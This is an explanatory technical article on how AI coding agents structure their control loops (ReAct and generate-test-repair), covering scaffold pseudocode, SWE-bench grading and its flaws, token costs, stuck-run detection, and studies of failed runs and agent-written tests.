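# Control loops in AI coding agents: ReAct, generate-test-repair, plan-execute, retry and tree search

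## Models, scaffolds and control loops

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. Someone describes a bug or a missing feature, and the agent searches the code, edits files and runs commands until it has a result. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and the open-source tool Aider. Each consists of a model and a scaffold, which is all the code around the model. The scaffold includes the control loop, which determines what happens next and when to stop.

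Many writers call the scaffold a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the shipped product and "scaffold" for its structural code when it needs to distinguish them, but acknowledges that the words are near-synonyms in practice. Benchmark builders also use "harness" for the program that feeds tasks to an agent and grades the results.

### What the model does and what the scaffold does

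A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (chunks of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or run a test on its own. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, so all the task information it needs has to fit within that limit.

Models are also stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next (Valente, 2026, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*). The scaffold therefore rebuilds the context for every call from standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and the record of what has happened so far. That record grows with every command. When it nears the limit of the context window, many scaffolds shorten it, which developers call compaction.

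The scaffold turns the model's text into actions by parsing tool calls. A tool call is model output that names an action and its inputs in an agreed format. Valente built a small teaching agent, Ark, whose system prompt instructs the model to reply with brief reasoning, one of five action names, and an input for that action. If the reply names the file-reading action, Ark runs the matching Python function and adds the file's contents to the context for the next model call. The text returned to the model after an action is called an observation.

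The model can't access the repository directly, and it receives only what the scaffold returns. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes an extreme case in Agentless, an academic bug-fixing system. In the version for Anthropic's models, the model calls an editing tool and always receives the same success message, whatever edit it requested. Agentless collects the calls and applies the edits afterwards.

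### One small bug fix

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Its validator tested each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break. The official patch, printed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places in one file. `\Z` matches only at the end of the text.

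Suppose a scaffold gives a model the bug report and a single tool that runs shell commands. The model first outputs a command that searches the repository for the validator's name. The scaffold runs it and returns the matching lines as the first observation. A step is one call to the model plus the actions it leads to, so this is step one. In step two, the model prints the file. In step three, it edits the pattern, but only in the first of the two places. In step four, it runs a short script that tries a bad username on both validators, and the second still accepts it. The model fixes the second pattern in step five and repeats the check in step six. In step seven, it outputs a message that the work is finished, and the scaffold stops.

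A trajectory is the full record of those seven steps, with every model output, action and observation in order. An attempt is one run from a clean start to a stop. A verifier is whatever evaluates a result. In steps four and six it was the script, but it can also be the project's test suite, a linter (a program that flags suspect code without running it), another model or a person.

Real attempts usually run longer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven current models on 100 tasks in large, unfamiliar codebases. Each model's median run took between 33 and 166 steps, and the number of steps had little relation to the score.

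### What a SWE-bench task is

The Django bug is also a task in SWE-bench, which Rombaut calls the de facto standard for evaluating coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and discarded any case where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

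For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has about 438,000 lines, and the human fix edits about 33 lines, so a good part of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) uses the term pass-to-pass for tests that pass on the original code and should still pass after the patch. These catch fixes that break something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, with one attempt per task unless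 a source states otherwise.

Because the grader's tests are hidden, a loop that repeats "until the tests pass" can only use the project's existing tests or tests the agent writes itself. A patch can pass all of these during an attempt and still fail the grader's tests afterwards.

Jimenez and colleagues ran their baselines without a loop. A search program picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in a single call. The best model in that setting, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By early 2026, the best published result on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness, was 80.9%. Models and scaffolds had changed a lot by then, and the task set was different, so the two figures cannot show how much the loops contributed.

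The benchmark has become less reliable for measuring the strongest models. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official patch for the Django username task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI judged almost 30% of the newer benchmark's tests broken. An absolute pass rate on either benchmark is therefore somewhat suspect. Comparing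 two scaffolds that run the same model on the same tasks is probably safer, since any answer the model has memorised is available to both.

### Five loop primitives

A loop primitive is a basic control structure that can stand alone or sit inside another. Rombaut identified five in the source code of open-source agents, and found that most agents combine several:

- ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"): the model picks one action, receives the observation, and picks the next, until it declares itself finished or hits a limit.
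- Generate-test-repair: the model writes a change, a verifier checks it, and any failure report goes back to the model for another try.
- Plan-execute: the agent settles on a list of steps first and carries them out afterwards.
- Retry: the agent makes several attempts at the whole task, and some rule or judge picks one result.
- Tree search: the agent branches from partly finished solutions, compares the branches, and puts further work into the promising ones.

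### Loops in code and loops performed by the model

Two agents can both "test and repair" while working quite differently inside. Here is the core of a plain ReAct scaffold, reduced to pseudocode:

```
while steps < limit:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply means "finished": stop
    observation = run(reply.action)
    context = context + reply + observation
```

No line of this program mentions tests. They run only when the model happens to write an action that runs them, and a repair follows only if the model reads the log and acts on it. The model performs the test-and-repair loop of its own accord, inside a program that knows nothing about it. A scaffold that enforces the loop looks more like this:

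```
repeat up to N times:
    apply(model(context))
    log = run_tests()
    if log shows no failure: stop
    context = context + log
```

Here the program itself runs the tests and calls the model again. Aider does this when its checks are on. After each edit it runs a linter and the tests and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times by default. Ark is like the first program. It has an action for running tests, and its system prompt tells the model to use it when a task involves fixing or confirming behaviour, but its 18-line loop doesn't check whether the model did.

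Many developers keep a file of project rules that the scaffold pastes into the context. Rombaut gives the example of a rule to always run the tests before committing a change. Such a rule is text that makes testing more likely, but the model may not follow it. This makes it different from a loop in code, though the two are easy to confuse.

The two cases can be told apart by imagining that the model is replaced with a dummy that writes one faulty edit and then announces that it has finished. If the tests still run, and a failure still leads to another call to the dummy, the loop is in the code. Aider would run the tests if its checks were on, while Ark would stop without running any.

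Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, splits control between code and the model. When the model tries to finish after changing code without fresh evidence of a check, Hermes continues the run instead of accepting the answer as final. The code requires the check, but the model carries it out. Whether code or the model is in control is best decided for each behaviour separately, since even the simplest agent needs some loop in code to call the model.

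Trajectories alone may not show whether the model or the scaffold is responsible for a step, because a model that runs the tests every time leaves much the same record as a program that forces it to. Telling them apart requires the source code or an experiment, such as deleting the instruction to run tests or swapping in a weaker model and seeing whether the testing stops. For closed products, outsiders can often only experiment.

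A loop written in code works the same way with any model, but it is somewhat rigid. For example, it will run the whole test suite even when only a comment has changed. A loop that the model carries out itself can adapt to the task, but it may vary with the model, the prompt and even between runs. Developers also move behaviour between the model's instructions and the surrounding software. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of Codex CLI from April and July 2026 and found that its newest prompts no longer included a rule against committing code, and that OpenAI relied on configuration settings instead.

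### Two studies of agent source code

Most of what anyone can say about how these loops look in real products comes from two studies that read the code.

Rombaut's April 2026 study covers 13 open-source scaffolds, chosen from 22 candidates. Rombaut described each one at a fixed commit (a saved version of the code) along 12 dimensions, grouped into control, tools and environment, and management of resources such as context. Rombaut cites a file and line number for each claim so that readers can check it.

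Rombaut, the study's only author, used language models to navigate the code and then checked their output against the source. Rombaut later reviewed 296 claims, confirming 267, correcting 19 and leaving 10 as minor simplifications, but this was not an independent check. The study excluded agents without readable source, Claude Code and Cursor among others, and did not measure performance. It can show that a scaffold contains a retry loop, but not whether the loop helps or how often users switch it on.

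Barbaste and colleagues read eleven production systems, mostly in versions from July 2026, and divided each into seven subsystems, one of which is the agent loop. Ten of the systems are coding agents, including the main agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The eleventh, OpenClaw, is a messaging assistant that hands coding work to other agents. Eight of the systems had appeared in the April edition, so the team could compare versions three months apart. Three of that edition's general observations needed substantial revision by July, which suggests that such findings go out of date quickly.

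They acknowledge that their evidence is weakest for Claude Code. Anthropic had not published the source, so they worked from a snapshot that circulated publicly in March 2026, and the product has changed considerably since. They too read code without running the systems on a shared set of tasks, and they give no line numbers. They removed benchmark scores from their comparison table because the developers had reported them themselves, using different models and settings.

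The two studies cover 18 systems in total, and six appear in both: Aider, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and OpenHands. For these six, the studies agree on the broad shape of the loops but not on every detail. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI among the agents that run commands in the user's own shell with no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues report that it has a built-in sandbox on three operating systems. The studies examined different versions, and one may have recorded a default where the other recorded an option.

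## ReAct: think, act, observe, repeat

Most coding agents run on a ReAct loop. Rombaut found it to be the main control structure in seven of the 13 scaffolds, and Barbaste and colleagues, who use the term more loosely, count all 11 of their systems as variations on it. ReAct comes from a 2022 paper that was not about code.

### The 2022 experiments

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and acting, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it can't look anything up, so an invented fact goes uncorrected. Other systems had models issue commands without writing down any reasoning.

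Let A be the set of actions that do something outside the model, such as searching Wikipedia. ReAct adds L, the set of all possible text, so the model can choose from A ∪ L at each step. An output from L is called a thought. Its only effect is to add text to the context, which the model reads at later steps, and it returns no observation.

The main results come from PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. The prompt held one to six hand-written examples of thoughts, actions and observations for the model to imitate. Two of the four tasks used Wikipedia. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one article, and FEVER has claims to confirm or refute. In both, the model could search for an article, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. The other two tasks were ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products.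 The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Thoughts only (chain of thought) | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| System trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

ReAct beat the actions-only version on all four tasks, by a little on the Wikipedia tasks and by a lot on the other two. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct's average there was 57 and its worst was 48, still above the best actions-only result. ReAct had mixed results against chain of thought, and systems trained for question answering did far better than both methods.

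Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from chain of thought. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought. ReAct runs also frequently got stuck repeating the same thought and action, which did not happen with chain of thought. The researchers suspected that the cause was the decoding method, which always took the most probable next token. Developers of coding agents still write code to detect such loops.

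The researchers limited runs to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because more steps didn't help. These runs were much shorter than Pigott's recent coding runs.

### Tool calls and reasoning trained into the model

In 2022 the prompt alone defined the format. Ark still works that way, so it depends on the model following the format. Valente started with two open-weight Qwen models and gave up on them, partly because they didn't follow the protocol reliably.

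AI companies have since trained models to produce tool calls in a fixed structure and to reason before they act. In Codex CLI, as Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the scaffold sends a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and typed inputs. The model replies with separate items, such as one for reasoning and one for a shell command. The prompt no longer needs examples of the format. Gulati (2025) points out in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that the scaffold also no longer needs a parsing step.

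The thoughts have also become harder to see, though the control loop has hardly changed. A reasoning item in Codex contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block. Codex sends the block back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it so the model can build on earlier reasoning that the user can't read in full.

### The mini-SWE-agent loop, line by line

mini-SWE-agent comes from the team behind SWE-agent, an earlier research agent. It has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the shell. Its developers kept it small on purpose, to see how much a model can do without elaborate scaffolding. In pseudocode, the loop is roughly this:

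```
1  messages = [system prompt, task]
2  repeat:
3      if steps, cost or time are over the limit: stop
4      reply = model(messages)
5      messages = messages + reply
6      for each command in reply:
7          output = run(command)
8          if the completion marker appears: stop
9          messages = messages + output
```

Line 1 fills in two templates, one with general instructions and one with the task. Line 3 checks the budget before the model call, so a run that has used up its budget doesn't make another call. Line 4 sends the entire list every time because the model is stateless. Line 7 starts a new process for each command, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. Line 9 adds the observation to the list, and the loop returns to line 3. The seven-step Django repair would go through this loop seven times, with the completion marker in the last pass.

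The real code controls its loop with exceptions, Python's mechanism for breaking out of the normal flow. Gulati divides them by whether they end the run. The completion marker triggers an exception that ends the run. After a malformed reply or a command that takes too long, the code adds the error message to the list and the model tries again. Of the 13 scaffolds Rombaut examined, this is the only one that controls its loop with exceptions. Eight use an ordinary while loop, and Cline, an agent for code editors, uses a function that calls itself.

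Production agents use the same basic loop but add steps to it. According to the documentation of OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, each step first checks for actions that were waiting for confirmation. If there are any, the scaffold runs them and returns. Many agents also accept several tool calls in one reply. Claude Code runs file reads and searches in parallel but runs edits and shell commands one at a time. Pi, an agent with a deliberately small core, runs none of the calls in a reply that hit the length limit, because a file edit that was cut off can be missing its last lines and still look valid.

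### What a long run costs

Since line 4 resends everything, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. Let P be the number of tokens in the fixed preamble (system prompt, tool definitions and task) and let each step add a tokens, counting the model's reply and the observation. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + a, and call number k sends P + a(k − 1). Adding up n calls gives

nP + a(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = nP + a·n(n − 1)/2.

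With P = 1,000, a = 1,000 and n = 100, the total is 100,000 + 4,950,000 = 5,050,000 input tokens. The last call sends only 100,000 tokens, so the scaffold has sent each token about 50 times on average. A run of 200 steps uses 20,100,000 tokens, nearly four times as many. Rombaut mentions an earlier study that named this the "token snowball".

In the 100-step example, halving what each step adds, say by cutting long test logs, saves 2,475,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 from halving the preamble.

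Prompt caching makes the repeated part cheaper. The provider keeps the computation it did for one request and reuses it if the next request starts with exactly the same tokens. In the example, only 100,000 tokens are new, and the other 4,950,000 can come from the cache. Bolin says that computation then grows linearly with the conversation, although the data sent over the network still grows quadratically. The bill may also grow quadratically. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the run would cost as much as 595,000 full-price tokens, and most of that cost would come from the cached tokens, whose total grows quadratically.

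A cache only helps while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Switching models, changing the available tools or editing the sandbox settings during a Codex run can cause a cache miss. An early version of Codex had a bug that caused misses by listing some tools in an inconsistent order. When a setting changes during a run, Codex now avoids a miss where possible by appending a message about the change instead of editing the earlier text.

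Compaction reduces the growth itself. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. If the scaffold in the example compacts every 25 steps and keeps a 2,000-token summary, the 100 calls send 1,450,000 tokens, plus about 82,000 for the three calls that write the summaries. With a fixed interval, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. But the agent may lose a detail it needs later, and each compaction invalidates the cache for everything after the preamble. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction and relies on the model's context window being large enough.

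### When the loop stops

In Codex CLI, Claude Code, Pi and the open-source agent OpenCode, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. This rule is simple, but such a reply doesn't always mean the work is finished. Bolin notes that it can be a question for the user. Someone at the keyboard can answer it, but in an unattended run the agent may ask which of two fixes to apply and then stop with neither in place.

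Requiring an explicit submission removes ambiguity about whether the agent has finished. mini-SWE-agent waits for a completion marker, and Ark waits for a "finish" action, as the 2022 Wikipedia setup did. But this adds another format that the model can get wrong. Ark, for instance, requires a patch with the finish action and keeps looping if its final patch check fails.

Both rules rely on the model to judge when the work is finished, though some scaffolds first require evidence of a test. Developers therefore add limits that don't depend on the model. Barbaste and colleagues list a default of 100 turns for Gemini CLI and 90 for Hermes. Mistral Vibe can limit turns, price and tokens separately, and mini-SWE-agent, which already had limits on steps and cost, recently added one on elapsed time.

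These limits control different things. In the worked example, the hundredth call sends 100 times as many tokens as the first, so a step limit is a poor way to control spending. A cost limit won't stop a run from spending an hour waiting on slow commands.

Scaffolds also differ in what they do when an agent reaches its step limit. Ark returns an error. Hermes gives the model one last call to summarise its work, so a person at least has a summary to continue from. OpenCode has no step limit by default, but if a user sets one, it adds a message at the limit saying that tools are now disabled.

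### Detecting a stuck agent

A limit will eventually end a run that goes in circles, but only after the agent has used up its whole budget. Stuck detectors are meant to catch the loop sooner. The approaches vary a lot across Barbaste and colleagues' eleven systems, which suggests that developers don't agree on how much of a problem looping is with current models.

OpenHands looks for five patterns:

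- the same action with the same observation, repeatedly
- the same action with an error each time
- the model talking without acting
- two patterns that alternate
- repeated errors about a full context window

The detector is on by default and users can adjust its thresholds.

Gemini CLI uses two checks to detect stuck runs, one of which takes more compute than the other. The lighter check computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool call and each chunk of text, and aborts after five identical calls or ten identical chunks. After 30 turns on one prompt, Gemini CLI also starts using a model from time to time to judge whether the run is stuck. The model can catch an agent that rewords the same failing search, which the hash check misses because changing one character changes the fingerprint.

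OpenCode reacts only when an agent makes three identical calls in a row, and it then raises a permission request so the user can decide whether to continue. Asking makes sense because the agent may be stuck, or it may be checking whether a long build has finished. A person can usually tell the difference, but nobody is there to answer during an unattended run. The check also misses an agent that alternates between two calls.

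Pi has no detector, turn limit or cost limit, which its documentation presents as deliberate. Hermes is close to this in practice. It adds a warning after two identical failures and can halt the run after eight, but the halt is off by default. Even mini-SWE-agent now stops after a set number of consecutive malformed replies.

It's unclear which of these designs works best. Barbaste and colleagues didn't measure how often a detector fires, or how often it stops a run that would have recovered. A missing detector probably matters less when a developer is watching the terminal than when a hundred runs are going overnight.

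### What failed runs look like

Several groups have compared the trajectories of successful and failed runs. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) studied OpenHands, SWE-agent and the research agent Prometheus on two subsets of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer on average in every case, by 12.6% (SWE-agent) to 82.5% (OpenHands).

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied fewer runs more closely. They sampled 40 trajectories each from OpenHands and two research agents, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, and labelled how each thought, action and result related to the next. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of consecutive actions were repetitions, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. AutoCodeRover had no repetitions in its successful runs and 7.3% in its failed ones. Repetition was rare in both groups of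 OpenHands runs, at 1.3% and 0.5%.

They also counted how often an action didn't match the thought just before it. In OpenHands, this happened in 3.5% of the steps in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. In one RepairAgent run, the model found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but then submitted an empty one, and the confusion lasted until step 38. Of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs, 12 contained at least one mismatch, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. However, the failed runs were nearly twice as long, so they had more chances to contain one. Per step, the mismatch rate was 1.4% in failed runs and 0.8% in successful ones.

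The length of an agent's run is hard to interpret. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps, which is also its step limit, so their length mostly reflects a scaffold setting. Task difficulty also contributes to the link between length and failure, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked this using 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Within each agent, failed runs were longer, as in the earlier work. But across agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Stopping a run just because it is long would therefore be a mistake on many tasks.

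Mehtiyev and Assunção think the order of the steps is more informative. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). With only 19 agents, these correlations could easily reflect the strength of the models. The old Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and did badly, but forcing it to read first might not have helped much.

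Many failed runs don't look stuck, so a repetition detector won't catch them. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, between 59% and 81% of failed runs changed the right files. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 small, seemingly easy tasks that no agent solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they chose the wrong place or scope for the fix, often treating the symptom rather than the cause. Their patches passed the agents' own tests.

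### Why these studies can't separate scaffold from model

When a RepairAgent run repeats the same action six times, the cause may be its model, GPT-3.5, which Bouzenia and Pradel describe as prone to trivial mistakes. The cause may instead be the scaffold, which keeps the run going until a fix passes or the run reaches its limit.

Comparing these agents doesn't isolate the effect of their loops, because the agents differed in other ways too. Each of Bouzenia and Pradel's agents used a different model, and RepairAgent worked on a different set of bugs from the other two. Partly for this reason, Bouzenia and Pradel make no causal claims. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' study, SWE-agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, while the OpenHands results were seven months older and used an earlier Claude model. Prometheus ran on GPT-4o for one subset and on Devstral Medium for the other. The gap between 12.6%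 and 82.5% could come from the loops, the models or both.

Comparing the failed and successful runs of a single agent doesn't separate the effects of the model and the scaffold either, because both are the same in every run. Separating them requires testing the same model in several scaffolds, and several models in the same scaffold, on the same tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção's data contain some pairs of this kind, but with only one run per task.

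### Is a loop without written thoughts still ReAct?

If mini-SWE-agent ran with a model that replied only with shell commands, it would match the actions-only baseline that Yao and colleagues built ReAct to improve on, so by their definition it would not be ReAct. The nine lines of pseudocode would stay the same, because the loop never checks for a thought. Rombaut classifies code, as do Barbaste and colleagues, so both would treat it as the same loop.

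Models with hidden reasoning are an intermediate case. A Codex trajectory may show only a brief summary before each command, but the encrypted reasoning goes back to the model with the next request. That fits the 2022 definition of ReAct, which requires a thought to join the context but not to be readable by anyone else. A scaffold that discarded the reasoning after each call would fit less well, because later steps couldn't use it.

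There is also some doubt about how much the thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, worsened the results. This weakens the original explanation, but the finding doesn't directly apply to an agent like Codex, whose model learned to call tools in training.

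The broader meaning seems more useful for describing control loops. In that sense, an agent runs ReAct if the model picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. Whether it also writes down its thoughts matters more to people who study or supervise it. Bouzenia and Pradel could count mismatches between thoughts and actions because they had the thoughts in plain text. An outside researcher studying Codex could compare its actions only with the summaries of its reasoning.

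## Generate-test-repair: letting a check decide whether to continue

A generate-test-repair loop uses a verifier to decide when the work is finished, whereas a plain ReAct loop leaves that decision to the model. When a change fails, the verifier's report goes back to the model, which tries again until a change passes or the loop reaches its round limit.

If the rounds run out, the user at least knows that the patch still fails. A wrong patch that passes the check is worse because it looks like a correct one.

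### Aider's repair loop

Aider leaves most decisions to its user. Rombaut points out that its model has no tools to call. The user picks the files, and the model replies with edits in a text format that the scaffold parses. The repair loop is the only part of Aider that calls the model several times without user input.

In the loop that Barbaste and colleagues describe, Aider applies the edits when the model's reply is complete, then lints Python code in three stages: a syntax check, a compile check and a run of flake8, a tool that flags errors and bad style. It also checks for test failures and for files that the model mentioned but had not received. Aider sends any problem back to the model in a new message, which for lint errors includes the code around the faulty line. By default, it sends at most three such messages, so the model gets at most four tries.

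Suppose a user asks Aider to fix the Django username bug and has added a test that tries a name ending in a line break on both validators. In its first reply, the model changes one of the two patterns but drops a quotation mark. The linter finds a syntax error, which Aider sends back to the model. The second reply restores the quotation mark and passes the linter, but the new test fails on the other validator, so Aider sends the test log. The third reply fixes the other pattern, the tests pass and the loop ends. The typo and the failed test each used one of the three retries.

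Without the added test, the loop would probably have ended after the second reply. Django's existing tests had never caught the bug, so a partial fix would have passed them too.

### Checking once, when the model stops

Hermes prompts the model for evidence of a check only when the model tries to finish after changing code. Barbaste and colleagues consider this the same function as Aider's loop, moved to the end of the task "at a fraction of the cost", although they didn't measure the difference. The saving could be large when tests are slow. If the test suite takes three minutes and the model makes twelve edits, testing once at the end instead of after each edit cuts testing time from 36 minutes to three.

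The disadvantage is that errors can be found late. Aider reports a syntax error before the model writes anything else, but a model in Hermes may build on a broken file for several steps unless it runs the code. The model in Hermes also chooses which check to run, and a narrow check may miss the error.

Other agents return feedback with each edit but don't use it to decide whether the run continues. OpenCode adds diagnostics to the edit's result from a language server, which finds the errors that a code editor underlines. Gemini CLI makes a separate model call to try to repair an edit that doesn't match the file's text.

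Frequent checks may also affect the design of the code. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on martinfowler.com, compares several workflows, including test-driven development, where the programmer writes one small test, makes it pass and moves on to the next. Agents told to work this way tended to keep whatever structure the first test had led to. Agents that designed the whole program first seemed to do slightly better on data models and edge cases. This evidence is weak because the explanation came from a Claude Opus model that knew which workflow had produced each run.

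### Early research on self-repair

Barbaste and colleagues see Aider's loop as a practical version of research on self-correction, including two methods from 2023, Self-Debug and Reflexion.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Xinyun Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a few worked examples in the prompt to teach a model to examine and rewrite its own program. The model could explain the code in words, and where tests were available it also saw the results. With tests, accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points. On a set of database queries without tests, explanation alone added two to three points. Self-Debug could also match methods that generated more than ten times as many candidate programs.

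Reflexion, by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), adds a memory. After a failure, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and reads it before the next try. For programming problems, the model also writes its own tests. Reflexion raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

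Neither result shows that repair is a better use of the extra model calls than new, independent attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared the two using equal compute in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on HumanEval and the harder APPS problems. Repair often had only a small advantage, and sometimes none. The main obstacle seemed to be that the models diagnosed their own mistakes poorly. When human programmers explained the faults instead, GPT-4's repair success rate rose from about 33% to 53%.

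These experiments used short programs and models that are now old. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), agents worked on SWE-bench tasks with tests they could read. Allowing up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83%. Most first submissions already passed, which left little room for improvement. The study didn't hold compute equal, so it doesn't show whether fresh attempts would have gained as much.

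### How a weak test hides failures

Arithmetic explains Reflexion's result on MBPP. Suppose 40% of a model's patches are correct, and the tests pass every correct patch but also 20% of the incorrect ones. In one round, the loop accepts a correct patch 40% of the time and an incorrect one 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, the tests fail and the user can see that they failed.

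Now allow three more rounds, each with the same odds. Let p be the chance that a patch is right and f the chance that a wrong patch passes. Another round follows with probability q = (1 − p)(1 − f), which is 0.48 here. After four rounds, the chance of having accepted a right patch is

p(1 + q + q² + q³) = 0.4 × 1.821 ≈ 73%.

For a wrong patch, (1 − p)f replaces p, which gives 0.12 × 1.821 ≈ 22%.

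| | Right patch accepted | Wrong patch accepted | No patch accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| Four rounds, all tasks equally hard | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Four rounds, half the tasks easy and half hard | 59% | 27% | 14% |

If all tasks are equally hard, the loop solves many more of them, but about 23% of accepted patches are wrong whether it runs for one round or four. The three extra rounds produce accepted patches for about another 43% of tasks, with correct patches for 33% and wrong ones for 10%.

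This calculation is somewhat optimistic, because tasks differ in difficulty and the ones that reach a fourth round are mostly hard. In the last row of the table, the model gets 70% of its patches right on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. The average is still 40%, but almost a third of the accepted patches are wrong. In the third and fourth rounds, the loop accepts more wrong patches than right ones.

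In a real loop, the model also reads the failure report. A good diagnosis raises p, the chance that the next patch is right. But the report can also raise f, the chance that a wrong patch passes, because it shows the model what the test checks for. Improving the test lowers f in every round, while raising the cap on rounds only gives wrong patches more chances to pass the same test.

### Tests that agents write themselves

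New features usually have no tests yet, so the agent may have to write its own. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how good such tests are. It gave agents written specifications for 165 open-source programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. It then ran each suite on an average of 74 faulty copies of the program, each breaking a single requirement.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught only 55.5% of the faulty copies. It seemed to interpret the specifications correctly, since 96.1% of its tests passed on the correct program. When it wrote the programs itself, its code passed 91.8% of the reference tests. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1% of the faulty copies, and the other four models each caught less than 40% at their default settings.

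Many of the test suites were too small or missed important combinations of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a faulty copy of the program ignored the second path. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two paths and caught the fault, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one. Letting agents run the correct program while they wrote their tests didn't improve the scores, so Egashira and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in test design.

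If 44.5% of wrong patches passed, four rounds with equally hard tasks would end with 59% right patches and 40% wrong ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary bugs. Egashira and colleagues built their faults to be narrow, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. A typical wrong patch may fail more tests.

It's less clear how much an agent's own tests affect the final result. Chen, Peng and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), using mini-SWE-agent, which leaves testing to the model. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models differ in other ways too, Chen and colleagues also compared each model with itself under different prompts.

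| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

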